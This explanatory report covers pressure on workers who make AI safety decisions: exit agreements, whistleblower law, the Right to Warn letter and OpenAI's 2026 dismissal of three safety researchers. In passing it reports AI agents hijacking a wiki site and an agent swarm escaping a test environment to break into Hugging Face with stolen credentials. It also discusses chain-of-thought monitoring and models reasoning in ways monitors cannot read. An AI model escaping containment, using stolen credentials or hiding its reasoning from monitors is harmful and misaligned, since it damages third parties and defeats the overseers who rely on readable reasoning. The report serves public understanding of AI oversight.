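# Pressure on Workers over AI Safety Decisions: Tactics, Legal Protection, Reporting Channels and Employers' Duties

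## Who makes safety decisions about AI, and what counts as pressure on them?

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) rely on some of their workers to judge whether a system is safe. A safety decision determines whether a company may train a system further, release it, use it, or let a person overrule it. Test results that someone else relies on to make such a decision also count. These decisions can delay a launch or cost a company a lot of money, and the people who make them are usually paid by that company. Since 2024, some of them have complained that employers punished them or bound them to silence. Employers usually respond that they were enforcing ordinary rules, most often on confidential information. Judging these disputes requires some knowledge of who does this work and what employment law allows employers to do to them.

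### The people who decide

Evaluators at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, test new models before release to find out whether they can, for example, plan a cyberattack. Other evaluators work for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that a company allows to examine its models or safety practices. In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed agreements with four of these organisations, including METR, a nonprofit research group. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what the four may access when their work requires it: source code, training data, monitoring systems and researchers.

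Other researchers monitor models during training or while the company's own staff use them. OpenAI's plans for this work include an alert that notifies a person on call and can pause a training run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Managers approve the tests and the argument that it is safe to continue training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out the company's view that any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) should have structured safety documents before it continues. Ideally, each would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. According to the journalist Bu (卜) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague writes a dissenting report that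 looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.

Reviewers then approve or block the system. Front-line staff may also overrule an AI's output. For example, a nurse might set aside an automated warning, or a caseworker might reject a benefits score. These staff did not build the system and may know little about how it works, but they are often the last human check on how it affects a particular person.

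How much these people actually decide varies. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff test each covered model before release and send a write-up of the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group judges how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision. The group cannot hold up that decision (in OpenAI's wording, it has no ability to "filibuster"), though the board of directors can reverse it. The company's leaders also appoint the group's members to one-year terms, so a member who hopes for another term depends on the people whose launches the group reviews.

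The 2026 training guidelines are stricter on this point. Bu reports that each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto a run alone. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of a finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

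Evaluators and monitors usually have no vote, but they still matter to someone who wants a particular outcome, because the people who vote read their findings.

### Why staff know of a danger first

Staff are often the first to see a model's risks because they test it before anyone outside the company can use it. Companies then often use the model internally, and frontier developers increasingly use their strongest models for their own engineering and research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that outsiders' inability to see this use is a significant risk. Expertise is also scarce. The lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often only the people who helped create a model can identify its risks. Trade secrecy further limits what outsiders know, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial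 Intelligence* (2026) treats this as the most important argument for attending to whistleblowers in AI.

Companies can take months to disclose safety problems. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* was published on 16 September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that the company had observed in its models over the previous half-year. In another incident, OpenAI's agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed nothing until independent researchers revealed the incident.

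SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law, has required large developers to report certain incidents to the state since January 2026, but the company makes the first judgement on which incidents qualify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "employee escalation" as one of several ways an incident may come to light, after which the company analyses whether the law requires it to tell anyone. If the company wrongly decides that it need not report, the employee who escalated the incident may be one of very few people who could alert the state.

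### The forms pressure takes

American employers have broad power to fire workers because nearly every US state treats employment as at will. Either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law forbids that reason. Lawyers call a step that leaves a worker materially worse off an adverse action. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, has a typical list: discharge, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting, harassment and any other discrimination (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

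Pressure includes more than adverse action. It can be a term in a contract the worker signed on the first day, or it can come from someone other than the employer. Almost every form of pressure also has an innocent counterpart that looks much like it. The examples here are invented, except for OpenAI's 2024 exit papers.

| Form | Example | The innocent twin |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal, or the threat of it | A company fires a researcher a week after a critical memo | The researcher broke a rule that the company enforces against everyone |
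| Loss of equity | OpenAI's exit papers put leavers' vested equity (shares or share-like rights already earned) at risk unless they signed | A share plan cancels unearned shares for everyone who leaves |
| Gag clause | A non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company, stops a former evaluator from repeating public facts | A confidentiality clause covers source code |
| Removal from a project | A manager moves an evaluator off a model after a bad test result | The project needs different skills |
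| Investigation | Security staff search the messages of the one person who objected | Security staff trace a real leak, whoever caused it |
| Discrediting | An executive tells colleagues that a critic is unstable | The company corrects a factual error in the criticism |
| Targets that punish dissent | A claims reviewer loses a bonus for departing too often from the AI's recommendation | The target measures how often the reviewer turns out to be right |
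| Threats from outside | A stranger publishes an evaluator's home address | A customer complains about a delayed launch |

Some threats work even if no one carries them out. Bullock and Arnold think a court might well refuse to enforce a broad gag clause against a genuine whistleblower, but the prospect of a lawsuit can keep a person quiet even if the company would lose. Gitau and colleagues add that a worker whose visa depends on the job has more than a salary to lose, and they consider the federal bill's list deficient because it leaves out visas.

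Shorter deadlines are harder to classify as pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* (2025) mentions reports that OpenAI had made its safety reviews much shorter since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness, replied that automation had allowed "a good balance". A shorter deadline may reflect better tools, or it may leave an evaluator too little time to find problems, and it is impossible to tell which from the deadline alone.

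Workers may stay silent about safety concerns without any action by their employer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) attributes staff's self-censorship in front of outside reviewers partly to the gains they share when a model ships or the company's value rises. Staff who own shares would be putting their own savings at risk by speaking up, and their friends' savings too. When a colleague has been punished for speaking, other workers who saw it may also stay silent, which is known as the chilling effect. Jasmine Wang, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, described the message to those who remained as "you could be next", an interpretation OpenAI rejects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

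### Telling pressure from ordinary management

Employers may give orders, and an order isn't pressure just because a safety worker dislikes it. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model is dangerous, and the chief executive considers the report but releases the model anyway. The chief executive has overruled the evaluator, perhaps unwisely, but hasn't pressured them. Pressure begins when the evaluator is penalized for the finding or learns beforehand which finding the company wants.

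This is harder because AI companies have real secrets to protect. A rival that obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, has more or less obtained the product. Bullock and Arnold favour stronger whistleblower law but acknowledge that a careless version might let disgruntled staff pass technical secrets to competitors. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar concession in their June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called for freedom to criticise "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".

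The terms under which Apollo Research, another of the evaluators that OpenAI took on in November 2026, will publish its results suggest one usable way to identify pressure. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A similar test for a single employee is whether the company would have taken the same step if the finding had pleased it.

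People outside a company can seldom tell whether it punished a worker for raising a safety concern or for breaching confidentiality. The same document often contains both evidence of a danger and confidential information, since a report on how an agent escaped its test environment has to describe that environment. The company holds the personnel file and may have good reasons not to release it, such as a former employee's privacy. The worker may be unable to publish messages that would clear their name without breaking the confidentiality rule in dispute.

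Lawyers use the word pretext for a stated reason that hides the real one, and workers usually have to prove it with indirect evidence. The punishment may have come soon after the objection, the company's explanation may have changed, or colleagues may have broken the same rule and kept their jobs. These signs are useful, but they can also appear when the stated reason is real. For example, if a company investigates a real leak to a safety organisation, it will probably find the leaker among the staff who talk to such organisations most, who are also the most likely to have raised concerns.

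### Raising, refusing and reporting

Retaliation means punishing a worker for raising a concern or refusing to take part in something. It is not always illegal. Where employment is at will, the worker generally needs a law that protects the specific act. A report with this protection is called a protected disclosure. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content, who received it, and whether the worker reasonably believed it to be true, even if it proves wrong. Acts that seem alike to a worker can therefore have very different legal protection.

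Raising a concern internally means telling a manager, a safety committee or an internal hotline. Charlie Bullock, whom Nolan quotes, says that California law protects workers who do this, as it does those who go to the government. But Bullock and Arnold note that the state's general whistleblower statute covers only violations of law. They describe a hypothetical case in which a company's own test shows that its new model can plan cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds flimsy safeguards, misdescribes the results in public and releases the model. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in 2025, an employee who reported this, even confidentially to a government agency, might not have been protected, because it was unclear whether the company had broken any law.

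SB 53 has since closed only part of the gap. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg object that its protection is for reports of "catastrophic risk". That means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The imagined cyberattacks would fall far short of the damage threshold.

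Refusing to take part in a decision is different from reporting it. A manager who declines to sign a test summary she thinks is misleading, or an engineer who will not switch off a monitor, has not necessarily reported anything to anyone. US federal employees are protected when they refuse an order that would require them to break the law, but Gitau and colleagues find no equivalent in the federal AI bill and want Congress to add one. Their proposal would not help someone who refuses an order that is dangerous but lawful. The contrast fits a general pattern. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whistleblower protection is stronger for public employees than for private ones, while private companies build most of the large models.

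According to Bullock, California law protects workers who report outside their company to the government or law enforcement, but not those who report to the press or a private third party. He knows of no law that protects disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation, and doubts that any should. The signatories of the open letter argued that staff should remain free to go to the public until there is an anonymous process for reporting to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that staff should use that process first once it exists. Much of the disagreement is about whether the official recipients are able and willing to act on reports.

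The new arrangements with outside evaluators make this boundary less clear. An employee who answers Apollo's questions is speaking to a private third party with the company's permission, but that permission is not legal protection, particularly if the two sides later disagree about what it covered. The evaluators' own staff are even more exposed because, as Gitau and colleagues point out, a researcher at an evaluation organisation has a contract with that organisation and none with the developer. On a plain reading, the federal bill would not protect such a researcher who disclosed that a developer had reported its test results selectively.

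## How have exit agreements been used to keep AI staff silent?

An exit agreement is a contract that a company offers to a departing worker. The company usually pays severance, which it doesn't otherwise owe, in return for a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue. Some companies add a non-disparagement clause, which bars the worker from criticizing the company. A worker who dislikes the terms can usually turn down the money and leave. Until May 2024, however, departing OpenAI staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned.

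### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI is a private company, so its staff cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets them sell. In May 2024 Vox obtained the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles these shares. Under one clause, a former employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days lost all vested equity. Other clauses let the company cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and decide who could take part in a tender offer.

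A departing worker then received a letter repeating the 60-day condition, along with the release itself. OpenAI's release went far beyond a promise not to sue. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main terms. The worker agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises accepted liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur". The quoted wording does not exempt true statements. The secrecy term also meant that former staff could not explain why they never criticised the company, so outsiders could easily mistake their silence for contentment.

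A contract normally requires each side to give something. In the release that Vox examined, OpenAI offered the departing employee equity they already had. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Departing employees also had little time to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, although the incorporation documents allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, OpenAI insisted on the deadline. When another asked for two more weeks, it replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Most gave in. After one man found a lawyer and held out, OpenAI stopped mentioning cancelled equity and told him instead that people who didn't sign could not join future tender offers. Shares are worth little to an owner who can never sell them, so this threat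 was nearly as strong as the first. It also allowed OpenAI to say truthfully that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people). Time reported that he had about $2 million in equity at stake. He said this was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

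If he signed, he would keep the shares, worth $2 million, but he could never criticise OpenAI or tell anyone why he couldn't. He refused, expecting to lose the shares. This left him free to state his opinion of OpenAI and discuss public facts about it, though he was still bound by the ordinary confidentiality duties he had accepted as an employee.

It is less clear whether Kokotajlo lost his equity by refusing to sign. He said publicly that he had to surrender it to leave without signing, while OpenAI maintains that it has never taken vested equity from anyone, including people who did not sign. Both accounts can be true, since he had to decide before the company made any public promise, and the threat could therefore work even if OpenAI never carried it out.

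The LessWrong post estimates, from an incomplete list of former staff, that more than 500 people may have signed. Not everyone who stayed quiet did so for fear of losing money. Beth Barnes, then head of research at METR, wrote under the post that she had signed and that financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She cared more about being known for keeping her word, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information, and she had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism.

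### How the practice became public, and what Altman knew

In mid-May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future, more powerful AI resigned within days of each other. One of them, Jan Leike, at first posted only "I resigned", and people outside the company began to ask why former staff said so little. The Vox journalist Piper (2024) explained why on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. She had seen the exit agreement, which prohibited even admitting that it existed.

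OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day. He acknowledged a provision about "potential equity cancellation", repeated that the company had never used it, and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May Vox published documents that made these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about whether his signature contradicted his statement.

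Altman's signature proves that he approved the documents, but not that he had read or understood each clause, since chief executives sign many long papers that lawyers have drafted. However, this clause was unusual, and other senior executives had signed the letters and releases that depended on it. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for Anthropic, a direct competitor, declared in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, as Fortune (2025) reported. The filing supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The judge declined to accept the brief because its factual assertions did not help with the legal questions before her, so Markov's allegation remained untested.

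### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI apologised again and announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It would also release former employees from existing clauses, except where the company had in turn agreed not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes OpenAI's 23 May message to former staff, in which the company promised not to cancel vested equity whether or not they had signed.

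OpenAI kept its power over tender offers. Its spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. This reassures former employees who join a rival, but it doesn't clearly cover those who criticise OpenAI.

OpenAI's releases varied. It told one former employee that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which is weaker than cancelling it. It released another only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. Barnes doubted that her release email was legally binding, because the original agreement required both sides to sign any change. A former employee who had worked there in 2017 was released from the ban on criticism, but he thought he might still be forbidden to mention that the ban had existed, so he asked for permission before speaking about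 it.

To get round the secrecy, the LessWrong post proposed that former staff who were free to speak should announce it, which would make the silence of the others more informative. The idea was modelled on the "warrant canaries" that some internet companies use to signal that they have received no secret government order. When the post appeared, only five people had publicly reported a release.

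### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, as did two who had left. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. It called on AI companies to accept four principles:

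1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, including criticism in public, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
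4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle covers more than OpenAI had conceded in May, because excluding a critic from a tender offer would hinder a vested benefit without cancelling it. The fourth is the most demanding for companies because it would protect the release of confidential material once other processes have failed. The letter does not specify who decides that they have failed.

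The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. California had not yet passed SB 53. Confidentiality agreements allowed staff to complain only to the company that might be ignoring the problem.

The letter describes no particular incident at any company, and Platformer titled its article *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signers' confidentiality duties would explain the omission, but readers could not tell whether a signer knew of a specific danger they could not describe or was worried about the industry's general direction.

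### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers then complained about the agreements themselves to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates investment. This legal route does not require AI risks to be illegal. Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to enforce it, breaks the rule.

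A company can violate the rule even if it hasn't stopped anyone from reporting. In 2015, in its first case of this kind, the SEC fined the engineering contractor KBR $130,000. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no one whom KBR had stopped from reporting, but it considered the wording likely to discourage people from doing so. The rule also applies to private companies such as OpenAI. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology firm, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up the cash awards that the SEC pays to successful whistleblowers.

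The OpenAI whistleblowers' representatives described their complaint in a letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July 2024. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the letter public. It alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements could have led to penalties for workers who took concerns to federal regulators, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The representatives urged the agency to enforce its rules swiftly and aggressively, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

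Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for the revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades AI companies on evidence up to June 2026, lists the dispute over OpenAI's clauses but no penalty for them.

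Even a successful complaint would have limited effect on safety work, because Rule 21F-17 protects reports about securities violations. An evaluator who believes a model is dangerous can use the rule if the company has misled investors about the danger, but it does not protect them if they tell a journalist or another safety organisation.

### What other companies did

Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on LessWrong in mid-2024 that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had begun removing them and that people who had signed were now free to disclose it. He stressed that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity. Neel Nanda, a named signer of the Right to Warn letter, confirmed this from his own case. He left Anthropic in 2022 after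 six months and signed a secret clause in return for cash. He felt he had undervalued his freedom to speak, and Anthropic released him from the clause when he asked.

These terms were much less coercive than OpenAI's, because a departing employee who refused them gave up only money the company had not yet promised. But they also hid the agreement from outsiders. People who replied to McCandlish disputed his suggestion that the old wording had been unclear about this, and one wrote that the agreements he had seen plainly forbade any mention of the clause.

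Meta, which also trains advanced AI models, has gone further than either company by enforcing a non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, signed one when she left and later wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitrator, a private judge provided for in her contract with the company, barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a British member of parliament said that she faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta's defence is that she signed voluntarily. She did not work on AI safety, but Meta's AI staff can see what happened to her. The US labour board had earlier found some of the company's broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegal.

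By July 2026 the large companies differed mainly in their written policies. The Future of Life Institute scored each company out of ten on whether its policies explicitly state that exit agreements cannot block whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic and Google received nine, OpenAI seven, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI zero. A zero may mean only that the institute found no information, and Google's score is based on a policy that is not public.

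OpenAI told the institute that it now has non-disparagement terms only where an individual has entered a mutual agreement. Its confidentiality clauses could still restrict some public disclosures, with exceptions for reports made internally or to regulators. Under those terms, a former evaluator could criticise OpenAI using public facts and take inside knowledge to a regulator, but might face a legal claim for giving that knowledge to a newspaper.

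Equity can discourage criticism without any such clause. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and warned publicly about the danger of AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as saying that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". By his account, he left with no equity because employees must stay six months before it vests. Unlike Kokotajlo, he gave up shares he had not yet earned, under a rule that applied to everyone. Forfeited equity is also at issue in a lawsuit involving xAI.

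### What confidentiality can justify

AI companies have good reason to protect more than trade secrets. Safety staff may know how to defeat a model's safeguards or know of unfixed software flaws, and publishing this information could help an attacker. A company may also reasonably pay departing employees not to disparage it, since a former employee can tell a one-sided story that the company cannot answer without revealing personnel matters. A mutual non-disparagement clause also protects the employee, because it stops the company from disparaging them to future employers.

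However, trade secrets and security do not justify a ban on criticism. Barnes explained that confidentiality agreements already prohibit criticism based on what a person observed inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only when the critic relies on public information. Such a clause protects the company's reputation without further protecting its secrets. A ban on revealing the clause is even harder to defend, because it misleads people who rely on the former employee's judgement.

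A LessWrong post listed former OpenAI staff who had moved to government AI institutes and evaluation organisations, and argued that nobody could fully trust an evaluator who might be forbidden to criticise a company under review. One commenter thought the worry was overstated, since people in such jobs usually avoid attacking individual companies in public. Another replied that a hidden financial reason to stay silent matters most on the rare occasions when an official feels compelled to speak.

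Removing non-disparagement clauses would still leave workers bound by confidentiality terms, which Barnes considered among the strongest restraints. A term that covers everything a worker saw can stop her from revealing that the company skipped a test it had publicly promised, even though the information would not help a competitor. She might also fear that the company would enforce its rules on her more strictly or make life harder for her former colleagues. The proposed federal whistleblower act would stop companies from making workers sign away its protections, but it would not cover every criticism. Barnes also favoured a measure she credited to someone she called Paul. Companies would mark certain public commitments, such as a promise to pause development when a model reaches a given capability, and employees could anonymously add corrections beside them. Readers would learn that staff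 disputed a promise without seeing confidential test results.

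## Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in 2026, and what is disputed?

In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after an investigation into a leak. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext, and that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Neither side has published evidence that would prove its account.

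### Their work on readable reasoning

In late 2024 OpenAI released a model that writes out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before it answers. The model had better results in mathematics and coding, and people could check on it by reading the chain of thought. If an agent plans to use a stolen password, for instance, it may write the plan down, and a person or a second model that reads the text can catch it. Researchers call this property monitorability.

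Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that AI companies should preserve it. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All three researchers later worked at OpenAI, and they describe their jobs there in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter they published after their dismissal. Korbak studied why monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's newest family of models, called Astra. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misaligned behaviour. Wang, who had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases.

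Monitoring of this kind works only while a model thinks in text. Developers can design a model to do more of its thinking internally, in numbers that people cannot read, which may make it more capable. In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the most detailed account of what followed. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an internal chat channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets from the version he shared.

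Balesni wanted the whole industry to agree on limits to model designs, because a company that gives up a more powerful design on its own may fall behind its rivals. But negotiating those limits is hard without discussing the designs, which are among OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets. His work therefore took him close to the kind of breach OpenAI alleges, however careful he was.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

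In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. METR contracted Greenblatt to help it read the agents' logs, and OpenAI made Korbak its technical contact for the inquiry, which Balesni also worked on. The agents' written reasoning was part of the evidence, so the inquiry relied on the property that Balesni and Korbak were trying to protect.

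People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much the outsiders should see. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property out of their view, while Korbak argued that METR would get too little access. Three outside researchers spent six days on site over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. METR published its report in late August.

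Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's workplace Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak and colleagues write that the inquiry had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work. OpenAI says the three broke "clear" policies. If written rules for contact with METR existed by August, the company could show them. Without such rules, it would be hard to tell whether an employee broke policy or made a judgement his managers later disliked.

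### From the leak to the dismissals

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", although he also warned of an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. The company's security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set messages in those chats to disappear.

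OpenAI had another reason to worry about spies. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that a Saudi national was arrested around this time, accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms.

About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI accused three unnamed people of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information".

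Early reports differed on what the information was. The Journal's sources alleged that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the material under investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which is different from the design of a model.

### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

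The three wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group, and published the letter on 8 October. They made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep Sam Altman's promise of 12 September to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
- It should preserve the monitorability of its models, and frontier companies should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
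- It should support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations, and state clearly how staff may work with them.

On 7 October, the day before the letter became public, an OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. The company replied publicly on 9 October, and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the reply in full. In it, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that they would stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and that a public back and forth would not be productive.

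The agreement does little to settle why the three lost their jobs. As thezvi points out, OpenAI would have expressed strong support for the recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them.

### Where the accounts conflict

Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal as a reason for dismissing them. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the sole reason. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and it does protect a conversation if someone steals the phone. But it also deletes the record, so investigators could not check those messages for a leak and the researchers could not use them to clear themselves. OpenAI's suspicion is understandable, but the deletion is not evidence of what the messages contained.

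**Contact with outside researchers.** Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, without giving details. He said that "talking to METR was my job". He later told the Journal that the company objected to "unsanctioned channels". His two accounts are consistent if OpenAI meant his Signal chats with Greenblatt, who was working for METR, though "unsanctioned channels" is more specific than his first account suggests. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much" to safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. All three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

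OpenAI does not object to outside contact in itself, and says many of its researchers work with safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

The three also deny leaking the Astra story. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. But the article also publicised the trend they were fighting, which an investigator could see as a motive. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information or any other reporter. His denial does not cover whether the researchers told him something they shouldn't have, and on that there is only their word against OpenAI's suspicion.

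Even companies that are more open with evaluators guard their design secrets. When Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's in October, it told its own staff to share information freely but excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. If someone did disclose such secrets, the disclosure could therefore be a serious breach even if they meant well.

**The executive's email.** Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the executive had given her access so she could help with recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked the company to do so nearly a year before her dismissal. Her mail program showed both inboxes together, and she says she opened a sensitive message by accident in September, told the executive within minutes, asked again for the access to end and shared the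 contents with no one.

In its first statement, OpenAI complained of "accessing" information, but its spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. If so, OpenAI must object to something Wang did with what she saw, or to something else, and it has not said which. Much of this could be checked, because her request to IT should have left a record, her report to the executive should be timestamped, and mail server logs might show how often she opened the executive's messages.

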